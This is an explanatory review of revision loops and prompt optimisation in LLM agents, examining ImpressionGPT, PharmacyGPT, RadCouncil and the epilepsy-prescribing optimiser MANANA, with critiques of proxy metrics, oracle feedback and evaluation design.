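# Self-reflection and iterative prompt optimisation in LLM agents: does it improve reliability?

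## What an agent revises, and who tells it what is wrong

Self-reflection and iterative prompt optimisation are techniques for improving a large language model's output without retraining it. In self-reflection, the model reviews and rewrites its own output. In iterative prompt optimisation, a program repeatedly rewrites and tests the instructions that the model receives. Both are revision loops, which repeat a cycle of output, feedback and new output until a stopping rule ends it. Developers have built such loops into software that writes code and answers questions. Since 2023 they have also built them into medical systems such as ImpressionGPT, which summarises radiology reports, and PharmacyGPT, which drafts medication plans for intensive care. They usually hope that the revised output will contain fewer errors. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the loop revises and where its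 feedback comes from.

### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text it receives, called the prompt, contains instructions, the case at hand and often some worked examples. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) lists two other common parts, a role for the model to play and a description of the setting. Changing the prompt changes the output without changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) explains that even worked examples in the prompt leave the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, unchanged. It also notes that models can react strongly to small differences in wording and that improving a prompt by hand is tedious. These two problems are much of the reason for automating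 the work.

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, often with tools or memory, to carry out a task. Each call turns one text into one output, which the agent adds to a running record that it feeds into the next call. In the loops discussed here, the model itself doesn't change, so anything the system learns is stored in text that the model reads on later calls.

### Answer, case prompt, standing prompt

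An invented case shows what a reflection loop can revise. A hospital's guide sets the dose of an antibiotic at 15 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. If the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 50 ml per minute, the interval becomes 24 hours. The patient weighs 80 kg and has a clearance of 35 ml per minute, so the correct order is 1,200 mg every 24 hours. The prompt contains the patient's details but not the guide, and the model drafts "give 1,200 mg every 12 hours", which has the right dose but the wrong interval.

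A loop can revise the answer itself. A call to the model, or another program, produces a comment on the draft order, and the model writes a new one. A loop can instead revise the prompt for this one patient. The program adds orders that pharmacists wrote for similar patients, or includes the draft labelled as poor, and prompts the model again. ImpressionGPT works this way. In both designs, the loop does not use the revised text again once the order is final.

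A prompt optimiser revises the standing instructions for all patients. It starts from a seed prompt and rewrites it, perhaps adding a line about checking kidney function before choosing an interval. It keeps the new version if that version scores better on a set of sample cases. The added line then affects every later order, so a bad line can repeat the same mistake across a whole ward. However, the hospital can test a standing prompt on old cases before anyone relies on it, whereas a rewritten answer to a new case has had no such test.

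### Four sources of feedback

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of feedback as a central distinction in this literature. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) divides automated feedback into feedback from the model itself and external feedback, which comes from other models, tools, knowledge sources and evaluation metrics. A finer division is more useful for judging reliability, because a metric can mislead in ways that a test does not, and because some experiments use the correct answer as feedback.

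**The model's own judgement.** The same model rereads the patient's details and its draft to look for mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A second reading may catch the slip if the draft overlooked the clearance of 35, but it cannot supply the threshold of 50 if the model never learned it in training. In that case, the model may confirm the draft or change something that was right, such as the 1,200 mg.

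With a **proxy metric**, a program scores the draft on something that tends to go along with correctness. ROUGE-1, for example, measures the overlap of single words between a generated text and a reference text. Suppose the reference is the order for the most similar past patient, whose kidneys were healthy: "give 1,200 mg every 12 hours". The wrong draft matches all six words, while the right order, with 24 in place of 12, matches only five. A loop that keeps the higher-scoring text will therefore keep the error every time.

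An outside check can give the model information it lacked and locate the fault. For example, pharmacy software compares the dosing interval with the patient's kidney clearance and reports that 12 hours is too short. Such a check catches only the faults it covers, so a rule about kidney function won't flag a drug allergy. Unit tests for code, searches of a reference work and comments from a pharmacist are also outside checks, and they share this limit to different degrees.

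In oracle feedback, a program compares the draft with the correct answer, such as "give 1,200 mg every 24 hours", and reports any mismatch. Even a bare verdict of "wrong" helps, because the loop can revise wrong answers and stop once an answer is right, so a right answer is never at risk. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such designs as unrealistic, since a hospital that already had the right order would not need to ask for one. They nevertheless found oracle feedback in several influential papers. For example, one experiment with Reflexion, a 2023 method that stores written lessons from failed attempts, based its feedback on exact matches with the correct answers.

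*RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 hard problems from 11 domains, shows how much the source of feedback matters. When models refined their answers on their own, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With targeted feedback in plain language, proprietary models and large open-weight ones brought their answers to near-perfect levels within five turns. Such precise feedback is hard to get when nobody yet knows what a good answer contains, so the second result is probably closer to an upper limit than to what agents would achieve in practice.

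Good feedback does not guarantee a repair either. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors after detailed feedback, the best result, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%. Models can sometimes judge their own work well. Stav and colleagues tested them on logic formulas whose solutions are hard to find but can be checked clause by clause, and revision without outside help removed an average of 65.66% of the initial errors. The dosing case could resemble those formulas if the guide were in the prompt, because the model could then check its draft against a written rule.

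### Self-Refine

The best-known early design is Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. One model does all the work, in three steps:

1. Generate: the model receives the task and writes a first output.
2. Critique: the model receives that output with a prompt asking for specific feedback on it.
3. Revise: the model receives the task, the output and the feedback, and writes a new version.

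The critique and revision steps then alternate until the feedback includes no further changes or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. The process requires no extra training.

Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single pass by the same model. Most of the tasks were very different from dosing, such as writing replies in a dialogue, making code faster or more readable, reversing the sentiment of a review, inventing acronyms, and writing text that contains a list of required concepts. On several of them, judges compared two texts, and a higher score meant that they preferred the revision. The gains were close to zero on the school mathematics task, where an answer is either right or wrong.

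Part of the improvement also came from weak first prompts. Huang and colleagues re-examined the required-concepts task, in which the model has to work 20 to 30 given concepts into coherent text. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, whereas the feedback step had the model identify any that were missing. In the original results, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to include all of the concepts, a single call to GPT-3.5 reached 81.8%. Applying the Self-Refine loop to those better first answers took seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues report similar problems elsewhere in the Self-Refine experiments, including first prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. When the first prompt omits part of the task, a before-and-after comparison can't separate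 the effect of revision from the effect of fuller instructions.

### What it means for a loop to be reliable

The usual measure is average accuracy, the share of cases in which the final answer is right. For a revision loop it hides too much, because revision moves answers in both directions. Two further rates separate the movements:

- correction rate = wrong answers that a round makes right ÷ all answers that were wrong before it
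- regression rate = right answers that a round makes wrong ÷ all answers that were right before it

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a worked solution by another model, Mistral, in its prompt. Of its 81 wrong answers, 32 became right, a correction rate of 40%. Of its 419 right answers, 114 became wrong, a regression rate of 27%. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were swapped, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Reitich concludes that the two rates are not fixed properties of a model but depend on the operation, the tasks, the information supplied and the scoring rule. A regression rate measured on arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to the rate on prescribing tasks.

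Revision can greatly improve a model's overall accuracy while still breaking a large share of the answers it had right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Revision fixed 381 answers and broke 44, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. But only 230 answers had been right to begin with, so revision broke 19.1% of the right answers.

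Papers use different denominators when they report how often revision makes a right answer wrong. Stav and colleagues give each outcome as a share of all questions. On one set of 400 hard multiple-choice questions, they report that Claude Haiku 4.5 turned right answers into wrong ones on 13.25% of the questions. The model had initially been right on only 35% of them, so the regression rate, meaning the share of right answers that became wrong, is 13.25 ÷ 35, or about 38%. Accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5% because almost as many answers changed from wrong to right.

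A reliable agent must also get the same result when it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never the other half scores 1, while one that solves every task in half of its runs scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first lets a user learn which tasks to give it. A stricter measure, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls all-of-k, is how often all k repeated trials succeed. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each run, it has only a 59% chance of succeeding on all of five runs.

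Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness to changed conditions, well-calibrated confidence and the severity of failures. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A revision loop could raise or lower consistency. It makes several model calls instead of one, which gives two runs of the same task more places to diverge, though a firm outside check may bring them back to the same answer.

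### Where the measurements come from

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. A prompt optimiser uses a validation set to choose between candidate prompts. Its developers should then measure the winner on a held-out test set of cases that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt, because the winner's validation score is partly luck. Suppose an optimiser tries twenty prompts on 50 cases, and each prompt would be right 70% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score around 82% on those cases but return to 70% on new cases. Any rule about when to accept a revision needs the same separate test, and Zhang treats the results of such rules as exploratory where the records are not enough to establish that the evaluation was independent of the tuning.

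Several kinds of evidence bear on different questions about revision loops. Developers' benchmarks show what a loop can achieve on tasks, metrics and first prompts that the developers chose. Tests on past patient records use real cases, but they measure agreement with what clinicians wrote or did, which may not have been best for the patient. A probability model gives the correction and regression rates at which repeated revision helps, provided its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments vary the feedback while keeping the model and the questions fixed, so they can show what caused a gain or a loss. Tests of rewritten prompts on new cases, some of them clinical, show whether an improvement extends beyond the sample used to optimise the prompt.

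## Radiology report summaries: the ImpressionGPT loop and its benchmark results

A radiology report has two main parts. The "Findings" section describes what the images show, structure by structure, and the "Impression" gives the radiologist's conclusions in a few lines. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* that the Impression is often the only part the referring clinician reads closely. ImpressionGPT drafts the Impression from the text of the Findings, without seeing the images. Summarising this text still requires clinical judgement, because the writer has to decide which findings matter and how firmly to state a diagnosis.

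*An Iterative Optimizing Framework for Radiology Report Summarization with ChatGPT* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ImpressionGPT. The team built it on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and tested it on two public collections of chest X-ray reports. They kept 122,014 reports from MIMIC-CXR as a library of examples and 1,606 for testing. They used 2,400 reports from the much smaller OpenI collection as examples and 576 for testing. The impressions radiologists had written for the test reports served as references. These average about 22 words in MIMIC-CXR and 11 in OpenI.

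### How the loop works

The program first looks for old reports that resemble the new one. A rule-based tool, the CheXpert labeler, labels each report's Findings for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or support devices. This turns the report into a list of 14 numbers, with 1 for an observation reported as present, 0 for one reported as absent, −1 for uncertain and 2 for not mentioned. The program then selects the library reports whose lists are closest to the new report's list by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists.

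This coding is crude. A report that finds pneumonia and one that rules it out (1 and 0) differ by 1 on that observation. A report that rules it out and one that doesn't mention it (0 and 2) differ by 2, which counts four times as much after squaring, although the patients in the second pair may be much more alike.

The prompt starts with an instruction to act as a chest radiologist. The 15 nearest reports follow as worked examples, each with its Findings and the Impression a radiologist wrote, and the new Findings come last. ChatGPT then writes a first draft.

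Next, the program scores the draft against each of the 15 retrieved impressions and takes the mean. The score is ROUGE-1, in the form that balances missing words against surplus ones:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in the first text + words in the second text)

If the mean is above 0.7, the program adds the draft to the prompt under the line "Below is an excellent impression of the FINDINGS above". Otherwise, it adds the draft under a line labelling it "a negative impression". The prompt holds at most one good draft and as many bad ones as fit. It ends with a request to stay consistent with the good draft, avoid the bad ones and keep within a length limit. ChatGPT then writes another draft, and the cycle runs for 17 rounds.

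The loop doesn't use oracle feedback, because the radiologist's impression for the new report plays no part in it. It doesn't use the model's own judgement either, because the program never prompts ChatGPT to critique a draft. The only feedback ChatGPT receives on its work is one of two labels, which the program derives from counting words. *Large Language Models Illuminate a Progressive Pathway to Artificial Healthcare Assistant* (Yuan, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a review of medical language models, nevertheless describes both ImpressionGPT and PharmacyGPT as engaging in "self-reflection". That description could mislead readers, because ImpressionGPT's loop has no step in which the system could reread the Findings and notice, for example, that its draft had left out a collapsed lung.

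The published pseudocode also doesn't specify which draft the system returns. It stops after the last round without an output line, and it never stores the best-scoring draft. Read literally, it makes the last draft the answer, whatever its score. It also rebuilds the prompt each round with only the latest draft, whereas the text describes bad drafts accumulating.

### The benchmark results

Ma and colleagues tested the loop with retrieved examples and with the same examples for every report. The scores below are ROUGE-1 against the radiologist's impression, multiplied by 100.

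| Setup | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples, one pass | 33.29 | 33.48 |
| Fixed examples with the loop | 35.68 | 46.63 |
| Retrieved examples, one pass | 45.14 | 42.07 |
| Retrieved examples with the loop | 54.45 | 66.37 |

With retrieved examples, the loop added 9.3 points on MIMIC-CXR and 24.3 on OpenI. With fixed examples, it added only 2.4 on MIMIC-CXR. This smaller gain is consistent with the loop working mainly by pulling drafts towards the wording of the examples, since the wording of unrelated reports is a poor target. On OpenI, fixed examples with the loop did better than retrieved examples without it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to OpenI's small library, which has fewer close matches. OpenI's short impressions may also matter, because brief conclusions about chest X-rays tend to be similar even when the patients differ.

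Much of the system's advantage over plain ChatGPT came from the examples. Without examples, ChatGPT scored 20.48 on MIMIC-CXR. Fixed examples raised the score to 33.29 and retrieved ones to 45.14, so the loop added only the last 9 of the 34 points gained. Those 9 points put the system ahead of the best earlier method, a model trained on radiology reports that scored 49.13. On OpenI, ImpressionGPT beat that method by 1.4 points but scored slightly lower on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words.

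Ma and colleagues also report a factual-consistency score for MIMIC-CXR, which compares the disease-related observations in the generated impression with those in the radiologist's. ImpressionGPT scored 80.09, against 54.52 for the best earlier method and 45.23 for plain ChatGPT. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the output was clinically better. However, they don't report this score for retrieved examples without the loop. The retrieval step picks examples with similar disease labels, so it could account for much of the improvement.

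ImpressionGPT estimated costs on a sample of 500 reports. One pass with retrieved examples cost about $4 in total, and 17 rounds cost about $60, or 12 cents per report (roughly 0.7 cents per round). The first seven rounds raised ROUGE-1 from 43.97 to 51.53. The next ten added 1.84 points and raised the total cost from $30 to $60. At 20 rounds the score was 0.3 points lower than at 17, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs.

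### One report, word by word

The appendix follows one report through the rounds. The Findings describe an enlarged heart, a tortuous aorta and patchy opacities at the base of the left lung. The radiologist concluded that a "patchy left basilar opacity may reflect atelectasis" (partly collapsed lung tissue) and that infection or aspiration remained possible.

A single pass with retrieved examples scored 57.78. The loop's drafts scored lower at rounds 3 and 5 (53.33 and 55.00), but the score reached 68.42 by round 17. The round-17 text scored higher than the single-pass text only because it is seven words shorter, at 19 words instead of 26. Both texts share 13 words with the radiologist's 19-word impression, so the calculation goes from 2 × 13 ÷ (26 + 19) to 2 × 13 ÷ (19 + 19). This counts "opacity" and "opacities" as one word, which reproduces the published scores.

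The content also changed. The round-17 text drops a repetitive sentence about streaky atelectasis and adds "moderate cardiomegaly", which is in the Findings but which the radiologist left out of the Impression. It also says the opacities are "likely reflecting" atelectasis, where the single-pass text says "possibly reflecting". The radiologist wrote "may reflect", which is closer in certainty to the single-pass wording. ROUGE-1 does not measure this difference because neither "possibly" nor "likely" appears in the reference.

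The same case shows how hard it is to reach the threshold of 0.7. Ma and colleagues print the impressions of four of the retrieved reports. Against these four, the round-17 text has a mean ROUGE-1 of about 0.50, so on this evidence the program would have labelled its best draft a negative impression. The radiologist's own impression averages 0.699, also just below the threshold. Changing "left" to "right" in the radiologist's impression puts the disease in the wrong lung, but it raises the mean to 0.726 and changes the label to "excellent", because two of the four patients had their opacity on the right.

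The other retrieved impressions could move these averages either way. But this case is favourable, because three of the four printed impressions end with the same stock phrase. A text can average 0.7 against fifteen others only if those fifteen largely share their wording. That may well happen with short reports of normal chests, but it is unlikely for most MIMIC-CXR reports. Even the system's final output averaged only 0.54 against the one impression it was supposed to match. If most drafts fall short, the feedback in most rounds is another "negative" label, and the model has to infer what to change.

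### Did the feedback cause the gain?

Ma and colleagues tuned the number of examples, the threshold, the mix of good and bad drafts and the number of rounds on 500 reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set. They then reported results on the full test set, which includes those 500. This is a real flaw, but it probably had little effect on the results. The loop gained about 9.4 points on the 500 reports used for tuning and, calculated from the published averages, about 9.3 on the other 1,106.

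The lack of a suitable control is a bigger problem. The loop calls the model 17 times, while the baseline calls it once. The loop's prompts also end with an instruction that includes a length limit. Ma and colleagues describe that limit as part of the revision prompt, so the baseline may have lacked it. If so, the comparison has the same weakness as Self-Refine's test on required concepts.

The tuning results give some idea of how much the feedback contributed. On the 500 reports, one pass scored 43.97, and seven rounds with one good draft and several bad ones in the prompt scored 51.53. Seven rounds still scored 50.68 with one bad draft and no good one, and 50.31 with one good draft and no bad ones. If few drafts reached the threshold, prompts in that last setup would often have contained no earlier draft, yet more than 80% of the gain remained. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.50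 and 0.75 changed the score by at most 1.2 points, which suggests that the loop didn't depend much on sorting good drafts from bad ones.

A second metric, BERTScore, suggests that length is part of the explanation. It compares words by meaning rather than spelling, and it reports both precision (how much of the generated text has a counterpart in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference has a counterpart in the generated text). On MIMIC-CXR with retrieved examples, the loop raised precision by 4.3 points and recall by 1.3. On OpenI, it raised them by 4.7 and 2.4. The loop therefore seems to have removed surplus text more than it added missing content, as in the worked case. Shorter impressions can be better, but a single prompt with a length limit might have achieved a good part of this for less than a cent per report.

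Two small experiments would have tested the loop properly. One is that single call with the length limit. The other is to draw 17 drafts from the unchanged prompt, without feedback, and keep the one closest to the retrieved impressions. Researchers have since used controls like the second, sampling repeatedly and then taking a vote, to test self-correction on reasoning problems.

No radiologist rated the output. Ma and colleagues write that automatic evaluation significantly reduces the possibility of fabricated statements, but they didn't count fabrications with and without the loop. They also don't report how many impressions the loop corrected or made worse. They planned to bring radiologists into the loop in later work. Expert ratings are feasible for this task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes how a panel of experts scored a purpose-trained model's impressions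 for qualities including correctness, comprehensiveness and safety.

### How well ROUGE tracks radiologists' judgement

Later studies give mixed answers on whether a higher ROUGE score means a better report. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with six radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors in candidate reports for 50 cases. ROUGE-L, a variant that measures matching words in the same order, had a rank correlation with the error counts of between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on how the candidate reports had been chosen. This was better than some metrics designed for radiology. But ROUGE-L passed only 2 of 30 test cases in which it had to rank reports as three chest radiologists did, and it failed all three cases about the location of a finding.

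These results are compatible. Among reports that differ a lot, the one that shares more words with the reference usually has fewer errors. If two reports differ by only a word or two, the clinical importance of those words determines which is better, but ROUGE weights every word equally. Baharoon and colleagues chose the 30 cases to be difficult and to test the principles behind their own metric, which passed all 30, so the score of 2 out of 30 isn't a general failure rate.

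A revision loop needs a metric that can rank several drafts for the same patient. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Radiologists marked errors in 624 generated texts, three for each of 208 imaging studies. Across all the texts pooled together, ROUGE had no significant relation to the number of clinically significant errors. Among impressions of the same study, a higher score did go with fewer of these errors (rank correlation −0.215, 95% interval −0.383 to −0.042). Very roughly, the higher-scoring impression had fewer significant errors in six pairs out of ten, so a loop that keeps the higher-scoring draft would do somewhat better than chance. Xu and colleagues found no relation for errors of location or severity taken separately.

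Work on dental CT reports is a little more encouraging. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) reports correlations of −0.45 to −0.48 between word-overlap scores and the omissions that radiologists recorded, and weaker correlations of −0.32 to −0.36 for incorrect statements. This fits with how the metric works, since an omitted finding removes several matching words at once, while a false statement may differ from the true one by a single word.

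All of these studies score a text against the correct report for the same patient. ImpressionGPT uses ROUGE-1 that way only in its final evaluation. During the loop, the score measures similarity to other patients' reports, so even a perfect metric would be comparing the text with slightly wrong references.

Retrieved examples reliably make impressions more like the radiologist's. Sorin and colleagues found this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 599 reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. With GPT-4o, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.35–0.37 without examples to 0.44–0.47 with retrieved ones. They caution that such scores do not measure clinical correctness. One reference impression reads "Negative CT angiogram of the chest", while GPT-4o's version first rules out an embolism and then mentions a mildly enlarged heart. The two agree on the main question, but GPT-4o's version had a ROUGE-L score of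 only 0.087. A radiologist reviewed GPT-4o's 50 lowest-scoring impressions and found poor prioritisation or redundant detail in 37 and invented findings in five.

Clinicians' ratings suggest that examples help most with style. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt made impressions more concise and closer to what a radiologist would write, while completeness and correctness were already high without them. Examples can also improve style while reducing correctness. According to *RadTimeline* (2026), a 2024 experiment with Llama 3 found that examples in the prompt improved ROUGE-L, but human readers found more factual errors.

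### Later revision loops in radiology

A later system, which does include a review of the draft, shows the same conflict within a single set of results. *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System* (2024) introduces RadCouncil, in which one agent retrieves similar reports, a second writes the impression and a third reviews it. The reviewer receives only the Findings and the draft, and checks whether each statement in the draft agrees with the Findings. The writer then revises the draft if necessary.

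Compared with a single call to Llama 3.1, RadCouncil raised ROUGE-1 from 0.349 to 0.505. The researchers also read all 100 test cases and counted impressions that were inconsistent with the Findings. The single call produced 2, and the writer produced 10 when given retrieved examples. The reviewer then corrected 4 of those 10, leaving 6, and as far as these counts show, it made none of the other 90 inconsistent.

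The reviewer caught every finding that the writer had made up but missed all six errors about change over time. Most of these came from the writer adding "unchanged" when the Findings mentioned no earlier scan. The reviewer's stated reason was that if a report mentions no change, there was none. Radiologists don't follow that convention, so the error came from a wrong assumption about reports, and a second reading by a model with the same assumption would not expose it. The full system had a much higher ROUGE-1 score than the single call, but 6 of its 100 impressions were inconsistent, compared with 2 of 100 for the single call. The difference in inconsistent impressions could be chance, but there is no sign that the better score came with fewer errors.

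The models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, have long been superseded. A current model would probably write a better first draft, leaving the loop fewer errors to fix and more correct statements that it could make wrong. Word-overlap scores have the same limits whichever model is used.

Other designs differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. *Agentic LLM Workflows for Generating Patient-Friendly Medical Reports* (2024) applies Reflexion to letters that explain a report to the patient. Its feedback is a weighted score, 30% for readability and 70% for the share of diagnosis codes in the original report that a model also assigns to the letter. This score is still a proxy, but it is closer to the content than ROUGE-1. A letter that put a finding in the wrong lung could still lose no points if the code didn't record the side. *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT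 Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (2024) uses written comments from one agent acting as a radiologist and another acting as a patient. The loop ends when a further agent finds no critical comments left.

More recent systems write the whole report from the images. *Radiologist Copilot* (2025) has a quality-control step that checks a draft's format, content and language, then either passes it or returns comments for revision. *MARCH* (2026) reports on CT scans. Several agents revise a draft, and a senior agent merges their versions, criticises the result and ends the discussion once they agree. Agreement is a weak stopping rule if the agents all make the same mistake, like the one about "unchanged".

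The system in *TIM* (2026) generates reports for a patient's current scan and an earlier one, compares its report on the earlier scan with the radiologist's, and uses the errors it finds to guide its revision of the current report. Unlike ordinary oracle feedback, this feedback is available in practice because the hospital already has the radiologist's earlier report on file. It is useful to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes on both scans.

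## Prescribing systems tested on past patient records

Several of ImpressionGPT's developers reused its loop the same year to draft medication plans for intensive care in *PharmacyGPT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The data came from 1,000 adults who had spent at least 24 hours in intensive care in the University of North Carolina's health system between 2015 and 2020. The model wrote each plan from the patient's age, sex, race, diagnosis and other conditions, along with examples from similar patients. A program then scored the draft, added it to the prompt as an example to imitate or avoid, and called the model again.

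Prescribing is harder for such a loop than summarising. The Findings needed to write an Impression are already in the prompt, but the right dose may depend on a blood result that is missing from it. Liu and colleagues list no laboratory values among the inputs for medication plans, so the model could not have determined how well a patient's kidneys were working, however many rounds it ran.

### Two accounts of PharmacyGPT's feedback

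Liu and colleagues describe the scoring step in two ways. In the body of the paper, the program uses ROUGE-1 to compare a draft with the drugs that clinicians ordered for the same patient in the first 24 hours. In the pseudocode, it averages the draft's score over several texts called "Impression". A medication plan has no Impression, but the name fits the original loop, which compared each draft with the impressions of similar past patients.

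If the paper's written description is right, this is oracle feedback, because the program marked the drafts against the correct answer, with the same metric, before the final marking. The published score is then a poor guide to how the system would do for a newly admitted patient, whose orders don't exist yet. Running the loop on some patients, freezing the prompt and testing it on others would have solved this, but Liu and colleagues describe no such step for medication plans.

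If the pseudocode is right, the feedback is a proxy metric based on what similar patients received. A hospital could run that version on a new patient, and the published score would be a fairer test of it. But the loop would pull every plan towards the usual orders, even when the patient needs something different, as in the invented antibiotic case.

The prose is probably more reliable, because it names the drug orders, while "Impression" looks like a leftover from the earlier project. But researchers who copied the pseudocode may also have copied the program.

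PharmacyGPT's plans had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.0739 against the actual orders. Plain GPT-4 scored 0.0466, ChatGPT 0.0404 and Llama 2 0.013. If a plan and the orders were each 100 words long, PharmacyGPT's score would mean they shared about seven words, and GPT-4's about five. Such low scores don't prove that the drugs were wrong, because ROUGE-1 also penalises differences in length. A 300-word plan that contained every word of a 30-word order list would score 0.18.

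Liu and colleagues don't report the threshold that separated good drafts from bad ones. The scores were so low that, if they kept ImpressionGPT's threshold of 0.7 and scored drafts against the actual orders, practically every draft would have been labelled "bad" and the model would have learned almost nothing from round to round.

No comparison isolates the loop's effect. PharmacyGPT adds both the examples and the loop to plain GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues don't report a score for the examples alone. In ImpressionGPT's larger test, the examples accounted for most of the gain. Liu and colleagues doubt that ROUGE suits prescriptions, since it rewards similarity to a reference text over accuracy, safety and adherence to guidelines. They write that critical care pharmacists took part in the evaluation and ultimately need to review the plans, but they report no pharmacist ratings.

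### Turning past prescriptions into standing lessons

A program can legitimately compare its drafts with real prescriptions if it does so on old cases and is then tested on new patients without the answers. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with MANANA, a prompt optimiser for children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reads a child's clinic notes and predicts which of ten anti-seizure drugs the doctor prescribed. It suggests three sets of drugs, and a visit counts as correct if one of them exactly matches the doctor's choice, regardless of dose.

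MANANA learns in batches of ten visits:

1. One model call reads the notes and the current lessons, and suggests three sets of drugs.
2. A second call compares them with the doctor's actual prescription, explains any mismatch and proposes a lesson. The lesson goes into a growing file of candidates.
3. After each batch, a third call reads the file and may add one rule to the standing lessons.

The third call should add a rule only if candidate lessons from at least two visits support it. This is meant to stop one unusual patient from shaping the treatment of all the others. Rajesh and colleagues describe the requirement as recurrence across patients, but their formal condition requires only separate visits, so two visits by the same child would satisfy it. One learned rule is to avoid stepping up treatment after a single seizure brought on by fever.

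A second version of MANANA builds a small set of specialised prompts instead of a list of rules. Each prompt extracts one kind of information from the notes, and the predicting call uses the extracted information.

Both versions learned from 50 patients in one cohort, with 20 more as a validation set. The researchers then froze the lessons and tested them on the other patients in that cohort (A) and on a separately collected cohort (B). For the version with a list of rules, the table shows the percentage of visits at which one of the three suggestions matched the prescription.

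| Prompt | A: visit 1 | A: visit 2 | A: visit 3 | B: visit 1 | B: visit 2 | B: visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 37.1 | 50.7 | 53.1 | 44.5 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Raw training cases, no lessons | 69.4 | 70.0 | 57.9 | 61.1 | 82.4 | 76.5 |
| Lessons without the recurrence rule | 71.8 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 78.8 |
| Full system | 73.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 72.1 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

These comparisons isolate the learning step better than anything in the PharmacyGPT or ImpressionGPT results. Much of the gain at first visits came from including local prescriptions in the prompt. The recurrence rule added 2 to 4 points in cohort A, where the lessons came from, and 4 to 11 in cohort B. One would expect this pattern if one-off lessons suited the patients they came from and misled the model on others. The specialist version did not show this pattern, though it also lost 4 to 9 points without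 the rule. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the full system did better in all twelve comparisons.

The specialist version's advantage over other methods is smaller. It beat GEPA, a general prompt optimiser, by 3.3 points in cohort A (95% interval 0.5 to 6.0) and by 2.1 in cohort B (−0.3 to 4.2). In a further test on US hospital records, it scored 47.3%, against 36.0% for the seed prompt. Two other general methods, TextGrad and ExpeL, scored below the seed prompt in that test, at 32.7% and 28.7%, so learning from past errors can also make a prompt worse.

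Many of the matches at later visits were easy to get. In cohort A, doctors left the drugs unchanged at 85.1% of second and third visits, so a program that copied the last prescription would be right about 85% of the time with a single guess. The specialist version of MANANA, with three guesses, matched 81.7% of these visits in one of the paper's tables and 87% to 90% in another. At visits where the doctor did change the drugs, it matched 39.0% in cohort A and 55.6% in cohort B, compared with 33.9% and 46.4% for a prompt written with clinicians' help. These gains of 5.1 and 9.2 percentage points are a better measure of what the system learned about changing treatment.

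Rajesh and colleagues also use the history of revisions to estimate confidence. They run a new case through five versions of the learned prompts and give more weight to the versions that did better on the validation set. If the versions agree, confidence is high. In cohort B, the top suggestion matched the prescription at 75% of all visits and at 95% of visits in the more confident half. A clinic could send the other half to a specialist. But the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs after the fact, and they don't report how many of the confident cases involved simply continuing the same drugs.

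### A critic and a set of safety rules

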